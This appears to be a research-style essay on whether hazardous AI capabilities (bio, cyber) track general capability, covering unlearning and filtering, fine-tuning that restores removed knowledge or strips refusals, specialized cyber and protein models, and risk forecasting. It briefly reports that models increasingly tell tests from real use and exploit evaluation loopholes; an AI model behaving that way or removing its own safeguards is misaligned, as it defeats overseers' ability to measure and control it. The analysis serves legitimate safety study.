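In one experiment, keeping the removable topics more separate also made the model worse on ordinary topics. Using the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text about a special topic could change the shared core. When it never could, the compute ratio was 0.90 for ordinary topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always could, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. The extra text improved the core but also taught it the topics that the researchers wanted to remove. A developer can choose a setting between these extremes, but can't get the best result for both kinds of topic.

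These methods all act during pretraining, but developers increasingly build skills afterwards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adapts routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. When a detector flags an attempt as unintended behavior, training skips the parameters the developer will keep and updates a removable part at double strength, which keeps the overall pressure to learn about the same. The paper targets bad behavior, but in principle the same approach could apply to a skill such as exploit writing if a detector could recognize it.

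### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering withholds hazardous text from a model. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER method uses some of that text to train the model to be bad at predicting it.

The researchers first removed the most medical fifth of the training text, measured in tokens. The model then trained normally on the rest, except that after every 50 steps it took one step of gradient ascent on a sample of the most strongly medical documents. Gradient ascent reverses an ordinary training step, changing the parameters to make a text less predictable to the model instead of more. Researchers usually find that gradient ascent applied after training damages a model's general abilities. Here, the ordinary steps seem to have repaired most of the damage.

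The effect on recovery was much larger than RMU's:

| Model size (parameters) | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 1.4 times | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 times | 20.4 times |

Each figure compares the fine-tuning needed to restore medical performance with the amount needed after filtering alone. At the largest size, restoring it took nearly fourteen times as much fine-tuning after DETER as after RMU. DETER had a small effect on general performance and a clearly larger one on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

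The rising trend is encouraging, but it started so low that recovery still takes very little training. Twenty times the number of tokens needed to undo the filter is still only 2.1 million, or 0.01% of the original training. The number needed grew about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while pretraining text grew about ninefold, so recovery took a slightly smaller share of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

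They measured recovery by how well the model predicted medical research articles. On medical exam questions, the two largest DETER models kept an advantage over document filtering even after much longer fine-tuning, but by then token filtering had caught up with them. This makes it less certain that suppression adds much to a very precise filter, and nobody has yet tried combining the two.

### Rebuilding a hazard from harmless parts

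All of these methods assume that a hazardous ability depends on hazardous material. However, Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that a model may be able to combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability. If so, removing the ability would mean removing those pieces, many of which are useful.

In designing WMDP, Li and colleagues reasoned that an attack needs several components, so a model that lacks some of them is less dangerous. They tried to write questions about components that are mainly offensive. This approach works unless every component is something that an ordinary biologist or programmer also needs.

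Like the filtering results, the localization experiments are partial evidence that models can't easily reconstruct a missing subject. Roland and colleagues found that the effect of removal grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. If larger models could easily reconstruct the subject, the effect should have shrunk. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, however, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by about the same amount at every size.

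Even a growing gap doesn't settle the matter, because the model without the hazardous text may be improving too. Suppose that

h = r(g) + s

where h is ability in the hazardous subject, r(g) is the part that a model can work out from its general knowledge, and s is the part that only hazardous text can teach. Removal eliminates s. Now imagine that, between a small model and a large one, r rises from 10 to 40 and s rises from 20 to 50. The effect of removal more than doubles, but the model without the hazardous text also becomes four times as able as before. If an ability of 25 is enough to be dangerous, removal makes the small model safe but not the large one. In that case, the hazard would still track general capability after removal, only later and from a lower level.

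How fast r grows probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning can't reveal whether an organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and much of laboratory biology consists of similarly arbitrary details about what works. Other knowledge follows from general principles, or from a few experiments that a capable agent could run. Cyber offense relies much more on this second kind of knowledge, because a model can test an idea against real software and immediately see whether it works.

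The existing experiments can't measure r where it matters most. Roland and colleagues judged their models by how well they predicted text, and in the sentences they examined closely, removal mainly affected specialized terms. That tests knowledge, but recombination would show up in long problems that need reasoning. They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers about subjects such as networks and cryptography, while ordinary code went to the shared core, so switching the module off might leave most of the skill needed to write an exploit. They also say that a clean separation may be impossible when a target ability overlaps heavily with desired ones.

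A better test would take a large model with a removable module, train versions with and without the module to reason, and give both difficult projects in the removed subject. If the version without the module fell further behind the full version as models improved, and its own results stayed flat, Barez and colleagues' concern would look much weaker. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation would remain after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

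A user can also supply the missing hazardous information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

### How much a low score proves

A low hazard score straight after an intervention is a poor guide to how much knowledge is left. These are Glarou and Jaggi's results for their largest models:

| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery |
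|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

By the first measure, RMU removed the most medical knowledge. By the second, it did worse than token filtering and far worse than DETER.

Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients to smooth its updates. In their work on DETER, Glarou and Jaggi tried using one record for both the ordinary and reversed steps. In a 224-million-parameter model, this tripled the rise in loss on medical articles, from 8 to 25. But nearly all the extra loss in these tests vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and full recovery took less effort than with separate records.

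General loss was 0.09 above the ordinary model's in both cases, but loss on biology abstracts rose by 54 with a shared record and by 2 with separate ones. An evaluator who checked only a broad average would have concluded that both models had lost only their knowledge of medicine. A stable general score is therefore weak evidence of selectivity unless the evaluator also tests the subjects closest to the one removed.

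A low hazard score after RMU can still have practical value for a company that controls access to its model, because most users can't retrain the weights. It also shows that hazard scores don't have to track general scores, since a developer can lower the former with little loss in the latter. But only the scores have separated, because the hazardous knowledge mostly remains in the weights, much as Fable 5 keeps the cyber skill that its safeguards block.

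A low score on a hazardous subject is better evidence that the capability is independent of general capability when the model never stored the knowledge in its main parameters, when it still does well on related subjects, and when restoring the knowledge takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never saw it. Filtering, selective gradient masking and GRAM come close to meeting these conditions for factual subjects in models of up to a few billion parameters. No published experiment has met them for a practical skill such as exploit writing.

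## Specialized training and narrow models

Filtering and unlearning are meant to lower a hazardous ability without changing general capability. Developers, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can also train a model to be better at one hazardous subject without making it more capable in general. In the first section's invented example, model B gained a residual of +25 this way. Real residuals range from almost nothing to a model's entire ability, depending on the task.

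### Models with no general score

Protein models process and generate amino acid sequences, and genome models do the same with DNA or RNA sequences. Neither kind can answer a history question or write a computer program, so a score based on ordinary benchmarks would not measure their capabilities.

Some of these models are very good at biological design. Biohub trained its protein model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences across all of life. A companion model, ESMFold2, predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures using what ESMC has learned. Researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that 36% to 88% of the designs for small proteins called minibinders worked in the laboratory, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies.

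Binding to a cancer target is a medical ability rather than a dangerous one, but these results show that advanced design skill in biology can exist without any general capability, so a trend line fitted to chatbots can't predict it. The filtering experiments on protein models and the tests of Evo 2 by Wei and colleagues showed that a narrow model's abilities depend largely on the sequences it learned from.

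### Data and size in genome models

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBench*, compared 66 genome models on viral sequences. In twelve of their tests, a model has to classify a virus by its place in the family tree or by the kind of host it infects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare categories the same weight as common ones. These are the averages over the twelve tests for some of the models:

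| Model | Parameters | Viruses in its training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | Only those that infect bacteria | 61.2 |
| Genos | 10 billion | None | 21.9 |
| AIDO.DNA | 7 billion | None | 62.3 |
| ViroHyena, large | 253 million | Yes | 44.7 |
| ViroHyena, smallest | 436,000 | Yes | 39.3 |

A model's size is a poor guide to its score here. Genos, which its developers built around human DNA, has more parameters than AIDO.DNA but scored 40 points lower. The smallest ViroHyena beat Genos with less than a twenty-thousandth of the parameters. A basic neural network that Ye and colleagues trained only on the classification tasks averaged 64.6, higher than any model in the table.

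To test the effect of data more directly, Ye and colleagues trained new versions of three existing model designs on a small collection of sequences from humans, many other species, and viruses, totaling 216 million DNA letters.

| Design | Original model | Version trained on the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| DNABERT-2 | 30.4 | 53.4 |
| Caduceus | 30.7 | 51.1 |

The new HyenaDNA version was also much smaller than the original. By comparison, increasing ViroHyena from 1 million to 253 million parameters on the same data raised its average by only 8 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training data matters more than a model's size.

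The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it changed two things at once. The new collection covered more species, and 23% of it was viral, while none of the three original models had been trained on viruses. The gain may therefore have come from the relevance of the data rather than its variety. However, AIDO.DNA did well without any viruses in its training data. Ye and colleagues suspect that it learned from fragments of viral DNA that survive in the genomes of other organisms. Among small models, relevant data makes the biggest difference, but a large model can learn some of the same patterns indirectly.

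A model that can recognize a virus also can't necessarily design one. Of the 1,143 viral protein sequences the models generated, only 22 had a predicted shape clearly similar to that of their natural counterpart.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Language models can also be specialized in hazardous domains, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public attempt to do this. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers played the role of an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods.

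The researchers produced three versions of the model: one that no longer refused harmful requests, one with further training in biology, and one with further training in cyber offense. They compared these with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a stronger general model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

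In biology, the specialized version scored substantially higher on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and was better at using a web browser. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the specialized version beat the expert baseline of 20%. In the earlier formula for a domain score, much of this gain therefore counts as elicitation rather than domain-specific training. The specialized version still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had added training data aimed at that weakness.

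The specialized version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The comparison slightly favors gpt-oss, since the other open-weight models didn't receive the same training.

In cyber offense, the specialized version of gpt-oss did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version scored at or below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models, including o3, failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints.

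Wallace and colleagues also tried cheaper methods. They trained the model on examples of successful solutions and used a scaffold, software around the model that had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods raised the success rate by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts looked more promising, and they estimated by extrapolation that 367 attempts per puzzle would bring the success rate to 75%. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

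The model's mistakes help explain why the cyber training did so little. It lost time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and abandoned good approaches too early. Most failures reflected weak general agentic skill rather than a lack of cyber knowledge, and gpt-oss had already had extensive agentic training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the specialized versions didn't reach the High level in either domain. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. But the study may have underestimated what an attacker could do, since the cyber training used only 264 puzzles and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also note that they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

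OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but made no such cut for o4-mini, which did equally well on general benchmarks. After Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same training against refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. Other differences between the models could have hidden an effect. Still, halving a subject's data seems to do much less than removing nearly all of it. Half the papers on a subject may still contain most of the important facts several times.

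### GPT-5.5 and its cyber version

A year later, cyber training had a larger effect on a stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders, in two stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the May preview was trained mainly to refuse less and was not intended to be much more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the full June version as more permissive and more capable.

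| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding and demonstrating flaws | 63.1% | – | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym: writing exploits | 26.0% | – | 39.5% |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the preview's CyberGym score, which works as a rough control. Fewer refusals raised the score by only 0.1 points, so most of the full version's 3.8-point gain probably reflects better skill. That gain was also larger than the previous gain between generations of general models, which was 2.8 points from GPT-5.4 (79.0%, according to The Decoder) to GPT-5.5.

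The biggest gain was in writing exploits, where the success rate rose by half. If OpenAI used the full benchmark of nearly 900 flaws, the difference is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals might account for part of the gain, because a model is more likely to refuse to write a working exploit than to reproduce a known crash, and there is no ExploitGym score for the preview.

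The GPT-5.5-Cyber result is better evidence of a positive cyber residual than the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 rather than a separately built model. OpenAI says the model kept GPT-5.5's general intelligence but gives no general scores for it. The company also hasn't disclosed how much extra training it used, so the result doesn't show whether an outsider could match it cheaply.

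The advantage didn't last long. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released later in 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym with its safeguards off. Specialization had already produced about four fifths of the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra, though OpenAI may have run the tests differently. If Astra's training included a lot of cyber practice, OpenAI moved specialized training into its main model; otherwise, general progress overtook the specialized model within months.

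### General models that design proteins

General models have started to take over specialist work in biology too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and ordinary computer code, without calling a specialized biology model for the design itself.

In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets, and the protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, including 18 for one target and only 1 for another.

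That hit rate is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model from 2023, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out. It is much further below Biohub's 36% to 88%. These comparisons are rough because some targets are far harder than others. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, GPT-6.2's hit rate ranged from under 2% to about 28% across targets.

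Specialized models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) lists ESMFold2, Biohub's own model, among the screening tools. The 10.9% hit rate is therefore the combined result of a general model and several narrow ones, and it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for the parts of six small antibodies that bind to a target. Of the 182 redesigned versions, 128 (70%) still bound. This task was easier because the starting antibodies already worked, so the two rates aren't comparable.

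The results of OpenAI's computer tests also varied a lot by task:

- **Building a protein around a fixed fragment.** An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.
- **Fitting a small molecule to a protein.** GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialized model DiffDock-L.
- **Ranking mutations by their effect on stability.** GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, up from 0.41 for the earlier GPT-5.6.
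- **Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence.** The general models were weak at this.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the high scores may partly reflect memorized answers. The last two results are better evidence on whether specialist abilities track general capability. The jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 suggests that some do, although OpenAI may also have added biology to the newer model's training. The weakness in structure prediction shows that a model with a leading general score can still be weak at a specialist task.

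### What sets the size of the residual

How much specialized training helps depends partly on how much relevant data a general model lacks. Protein and genome databases hold billions of sequences that narrow models can learn from directly, and most chatbot developers have little reason to train on them, so a specialized model has a lot of room to outperform a general one. Leading language models have already been trained on much of the publicly available material on hacking and virology, so further training on it adds less. Specialized training on text also won't supply the tacit laboratory knowledge that a general model may lack.

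The effect of specialized training also depends on whether results can be checked automatically. A program can check an exploit within seconds, so a model can practice thousands of times and receive a reward for each success. Checking a protein design properly requires making the protein, as Onava did 322 times, and checking advice on a failing experiment may take weeks in the laboratory. Specialized training should therefore produce larger residuals in exploit writing than in laboratory troubleshooting. The available results fit this: GPT-5.5-Cyber made large gains on ExploitGym, while the specialized gpt-oss stayed below experts at debugging protocols.

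Yet gpt-oss's cyber training used puzzles with automatically checkable answers too, and it achieved almost nothing. The likely reason is that practice with rewards needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In eight attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of producing a success to learn from, while one that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 4% chance. On the simulated networks, where gpt-oss never succeeded without hints, this kind of training would have had no successes to reward. The base model's strength therefore limits how much the model can gain from training on checkable tasks.

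### Multiplying general ability

These results bear on a broader claim, that specialization multiplies general ability and cannot replace it. Suppose a task has m steps that need domain skill and n steps that need general skill, such as managing time, using tools and recovering from errors. As with complete exploits, the success rates of independent steps multiply. With rates of d for each domain step and q for each general step, the chance of completing the task is

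dᵐ × qⁿ

Now take a task with five domain steps and ten general ones. Specialized training raises d from 80% to 95% and leaves q alone.

| | Success at each general step | Task completed before | Task completed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 80% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 4.8 points |
| Stronger base model | 97% | 24.2% | 57.1% | 32.9 points |

Specialization multiplies the success rate by about 2.4 in both cases. But the weaker model's gain is so small in percentage points that a test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss it, while the stronger model's gain would be obvious. This would explain why cyber training barely changed gpt-oss but made GPT-5.5 much better at exploits.

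The two cases don't prove that specialization multiplies general ability, though. OpenAI used different tests a year apart, and it may have spent far more on GPT-5.5-Cyber or had much better training material for it. A better test would be to give identical cyber training to several models of different sizes from one family. If specialization multiplies general ability, stronger base models should show larger gains in completed exploits, at least until the strongest models run out of room to improve.

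Protein and genome models contradict the broad form of the claim. They have almost no general ability for specialized training to multiply, yet they outperform leading language models at some tasks. The formula can still account for them, because predicting a structure or classifying a sequence is a single domain step with no general steps around it, so n is zero and q drops out. Specialization can therefore fully replace general ability on short tasks with a fixed kind of input and output, but it helps much less on long tasks that require planning and fixing errors.

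A narrow model can still be used in a long project if something else handles the general steps, such as choosing a target, preparing the inputs and judging the results. Until recently, this required a trained person. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design workflows. A general agent with access to such tools may be able to do things that neither could do alone. Its general capability score wouldn't reflect this if the underlying benchmarks didn't include those tools.

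The same formula may explain why a specialist's lead tends to shrink. If general training has already raised d to 95%, specialized training that raises it to 98% multiplies the success rate by only 1.17. A stronger base model therefore makes specialized training more productive at first, but less so once the base model has learned most of the domain skill itself. The exploit results may fit this pattern, since a general model has already overtaken GPT-5.5-Cyber. Protein design seems to be at an earlier stage, where general models beat older specialists on some computer tests but still trail Biohub's newest models in the laboratory.

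## Forecasting risk from general capability

General models can overtake specialized ones within months, so anyone planning for dangerous capabilities needs to estimate when the best general models will have them.

Forecasters often estimate a future model's dangerous capabilities in two steps. They first project general capability to a future date, then use the relationship between general scores and hazard scores in existing models to estimate how a model at that level would do on a hazard test.

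### Two sources of error

The first step can go wrong because general capability may not grow at the expected rate. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Using data from September 2026, it projects that a new record-setting model on December 3, 2026 would score 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0. At 14 points a year, that interval runs from about three months behind the trend to five months ahead of it.

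The interval assumes that the trend will continue, but the trend has changed before. Models that don't reason at length before answering had improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend from September 2024 would have predicted a top score of about 143 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Even in hindsight, Epoch AI can't estimate the growth rate precisely, and one of the four measures it checked showed no acceleration.

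Growth may have sped up again. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of the index and an internal model scores 186.3. Lifland compares this gap of about seven points to the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out two months apart. Seven points every two months would be about 40 a year. However, Anthropic's points aren't equivalent to Epoch AI's, and Anthropic's scores shift whenever it refits the index.

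The second step adds the residual. The relationship between general scores and hazard scores can also change. If developers start filtering virology out of their training data, a line fitted to older models will overestimate the hazardous knowledge of newer ones.

### How a residual moves the date

Let G₀ be the best general score today, v its yearly growth, and G* the general score at which a typical model reaches some level of hazard. The forecast time until a model reaches that level is

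T = (G* − G₀) / v

A model with a residual of r index points does as well in the hazardous domain as a typical model whose general score is r points higher. It therefore reaches the hazard level at a general score of G* − r, and the time becomes

T = (G* − r − G₀) / v

The difference between the two times is r/v. A positive residual brings the date forward by that amount, and a negative one delays it.

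| Residual | Change in date at 14 points a year | Change in date at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.7 months | 4 months |
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 10 months |
| 10 points | 8.6 months | 20 months |

At Epoch AI's current rate of growth in general capability, even a large residual changes the forecast date by less than a year. Faster growth reduces this error in months, but it also leaves less time to prepare.

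If the errors from the two steps are independent, their squares add. Epoch AI's interval for December corresponds to a typical error of about 3 points. If residuals are typically 5 points, the combined error is √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points, which is equivalent to five months of progress. The 5-point figure is an assumption, because few hazard tests have results for enough models to measure it.

Predicting a score on a given date can be harder than predicting when a model will reach a threshold. An error of 3 points on the general capability index shifts the predicted date by about two and a half months on any test. The same error can shift the predicted score by about 16 percentage points on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with general capability, compared with about 6 on one like WeirdML, where they rise more gradually.

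### Published forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether the two-step method beats predicting a benchmark directly. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group. For general capability, they used either the first principal component of benchmark scores or ratings from a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. These are the typical errors across six ordinary benchmarks, in percentage points:

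| Starting information | Direct prediction | Through chatbot ratings | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step reduced the error in both cases, although only slightly for predictions from training compute. When the researchers tested the second step alone, across all models instead of only the best ones, the error was 6.8 points. If the two tests are comparable, the second step accounts for about two thirds of the squared error in the best method. In that case, even perfect predictions of general capability would remove only about a third of the squared error.

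The test covered short periods, some only two months long, and the benchmarks were exams in subjects such as mathematics and science. It shows that the method can work, but not how well the method predicts hazard scores years ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues then applied the method to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They used chatbot ratings because these were available for almost all leading models. For January 2026, they forecast a success rate of 55% with a simple agent setup and 66% with the best public setups. They expected the best setups to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

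Elicitation can matter more than either forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup, and 62.2% with the best public setup known to use that model. A forecast fitted to weakly elicited results will therefore underestimate what a skilled user can do.

Ho and colleagues also tested the link between general capability and time horizons on held-out models. They fitted the relationship to about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variance in time horizons among the rest, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But they chose the held-out models at random instead of holding out the newest ones, so they tested this link rather than a forecast of future models.

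Their actual forecast was much less certain. They projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The growth rate behind it had an interval of only about 20% on either side, but the time horizon rises exponentially with capability, so the forecast's range was more than tenfold.

To forecast risk, a forecaster has to estimate how much harm an ability would cause, as well as predict test scores. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) address this for biology in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and include the effect of safeguards in their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success to double the likelihood of an outbreak. If the two quantities follow a simple power law, doubling novices' success would raise the likelihood by only about a third.

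Such forecasts are hard to check. This one depends on the result of a future trial, and outbreaks are too rare to show whether a yearly probability was right. Forecasts of benchmark dates and trial results are much easier to check, but an expert who predicts those well could still be wrong about outbreaks.

### Sudden rises on hard tests

General capability can rise smoothly while the score on a hazard test stays near zero and then climbs quickly. This happens when the test is hard and gives credit only for complete success.

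Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of them necessary. A model's success rate at each step follows a curve like those behind the ECI, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. If general capability rises by 14 points a year, the results are:

| General score | Months elapsed | Success at each step | Complete task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 160 | 9 | 88% | 8% |
| 170 | 17 | 95% | 38% |
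| 180 | 26 | 98% | 70% |

An evaluator with 50 such tasks would most likely see no successes at first, then about 4, then about 19, even though neither the model's general capability nor its skill at each step changed suddenly.

A forecaster who has seen only scores of zero can't tell how soon scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues report a similar problem with the newest benchmarks in their collection. Most models still score near the bottom of the scale, which probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. If a forecaster overestimates a hazard test's difficulty by five points, the forecast date will be about four months too late.

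Giving partial credit on a test provides earlier warning than counting only complete successes. In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while the average number of milestones reached less than doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, found that a jump under one scoring rule can be a smooth rise under another.

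Danger may rise abruptly even when a partial-credit score rises smoothly, because an attacker usually needs a working exploit and a nearly complete one may be of little use. A good hazard test should therefore report both the number of complete successes, which is closer to the actual risk, and partial credit, which is better for predicting that risk.

A model that completes the 20-step task 8% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent tries. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts could therefore benefit from the model long before it becomes reliable.

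### Fewer tests for Opus 5

In July 2026, Anthropic relied on general capability to decide how thoroughly to test Claude Opus 5 for chemical and biological risk. It ran only automated biology tests, with no expert probing for dangerous help, no trials of how much the model helped people, and no dedicated chemical weapons testing. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 didn't advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos 5, which had been tested much more extensively six weeks earlier.

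There is a reasonable case for skipping the most demanding tests of a model that isn't at the frontier. Anthropic's policy allows this because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Trials with human participants take a lot of expert time, and Anthropic released four models between May 28 and July 24. For known weapons, Anthropic already treated Opus 5 as dangerous enough to need the protections it had given Opus 4.8, so a more precise measurement might not have changed much.

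But the automated tests didn't show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Its virology score was slightly higher, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.802 and 0.872, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Its general index score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, and the upper end of its interval was six points above the estimate for Mythos 5. If Anthropic's points were equivalent to Epoch AI's, six points would represent five months of progress.

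Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger came largely from the three runs of the long, open-ended protein-design project. Anthropic acknowledges that automated tests may miss improvements in the general abilities that support research, and trials with experts are better suited to measuring those. The company left out such trials, so it lacked the kind of test most relevant to its explanation of why Opus 5 was less dangerous.

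Models with equal general capability can also differ in a hazardous domain, as the two models' exploit results showed. Automated biology tests make evaluators less likely to miss a similar gap in biology, but only for the skills the tests cover.

Not repeating all of the Mythos 5 testing seems sound for known weapons, where strong safeguards were already in place. It is harder to defend for new weapons, where the decision depended on whether the model could replace scarce experts in a long project. Anthropic could have repeated one part of the testing, such as the 16-hour exercise with biologists.

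### Whether full testing would give warning

More thorough tests might still give no advance warning. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below its threshold for helping to develop new weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but asked what result would have crossed the threshold.

The results Mowshowitz quotes leave it unclear how well general capability predicts risk. Graders estimated that the reports people produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

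Mowshowitz expects that someone will one day find a way around these weaknesses, producing a step change, but he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

This doubt seems justified. If a feasible plan requires many good judgments in a row, the feasibility score could stay low while each judgment improves, as in the 20-step example. The change could also come from a better way of using a model after its release, too late for pre-release tests to detect it.

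The same tests might still catch a step change in a new model before its release, which would be useful even if nobody had predicted it. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Developers could at least make their decisions easier to check. For example, Anthropic could announce in advance what feasibility score, or what gain over the previous model, would trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. Outsiders could then tell whether it had followed its rule.

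### One model and the whole world

Forecasters who know that a developer has filtered hazardous material out of its training data should lower their estimate of the risk from that developer's model. They should lower their estimate of the worldwide risk much less, because other developers may include the same material or deliberately train for the dangerous ability.

The first model to reach a hazard level is likely to score higher in the hazardous domain than its general capability predicts. If the gaps between actual and predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 index points, the best of five models with the same general score will be about 4.7 points above its prediction on average, and the best of twenty about 7.5 points above. At 14 points of progress a year, the first model would reach the hazard level four to six months earlier than forecast for a typical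 model.

If the leading developers all left an ability out, the date would depend on how far behind the other developers are. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models from three Chinese developers that often publish model weights. The last column shows the time from when the frontier trend passed each score to the model's release.

| Model | Release | ECI | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 9 months |
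| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 months |

Each score is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the lags could be off by a couple of months. The lags may also be too short. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap in general capability look smaller than it is. In cyber offense, though, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a lag at the short end of this range.

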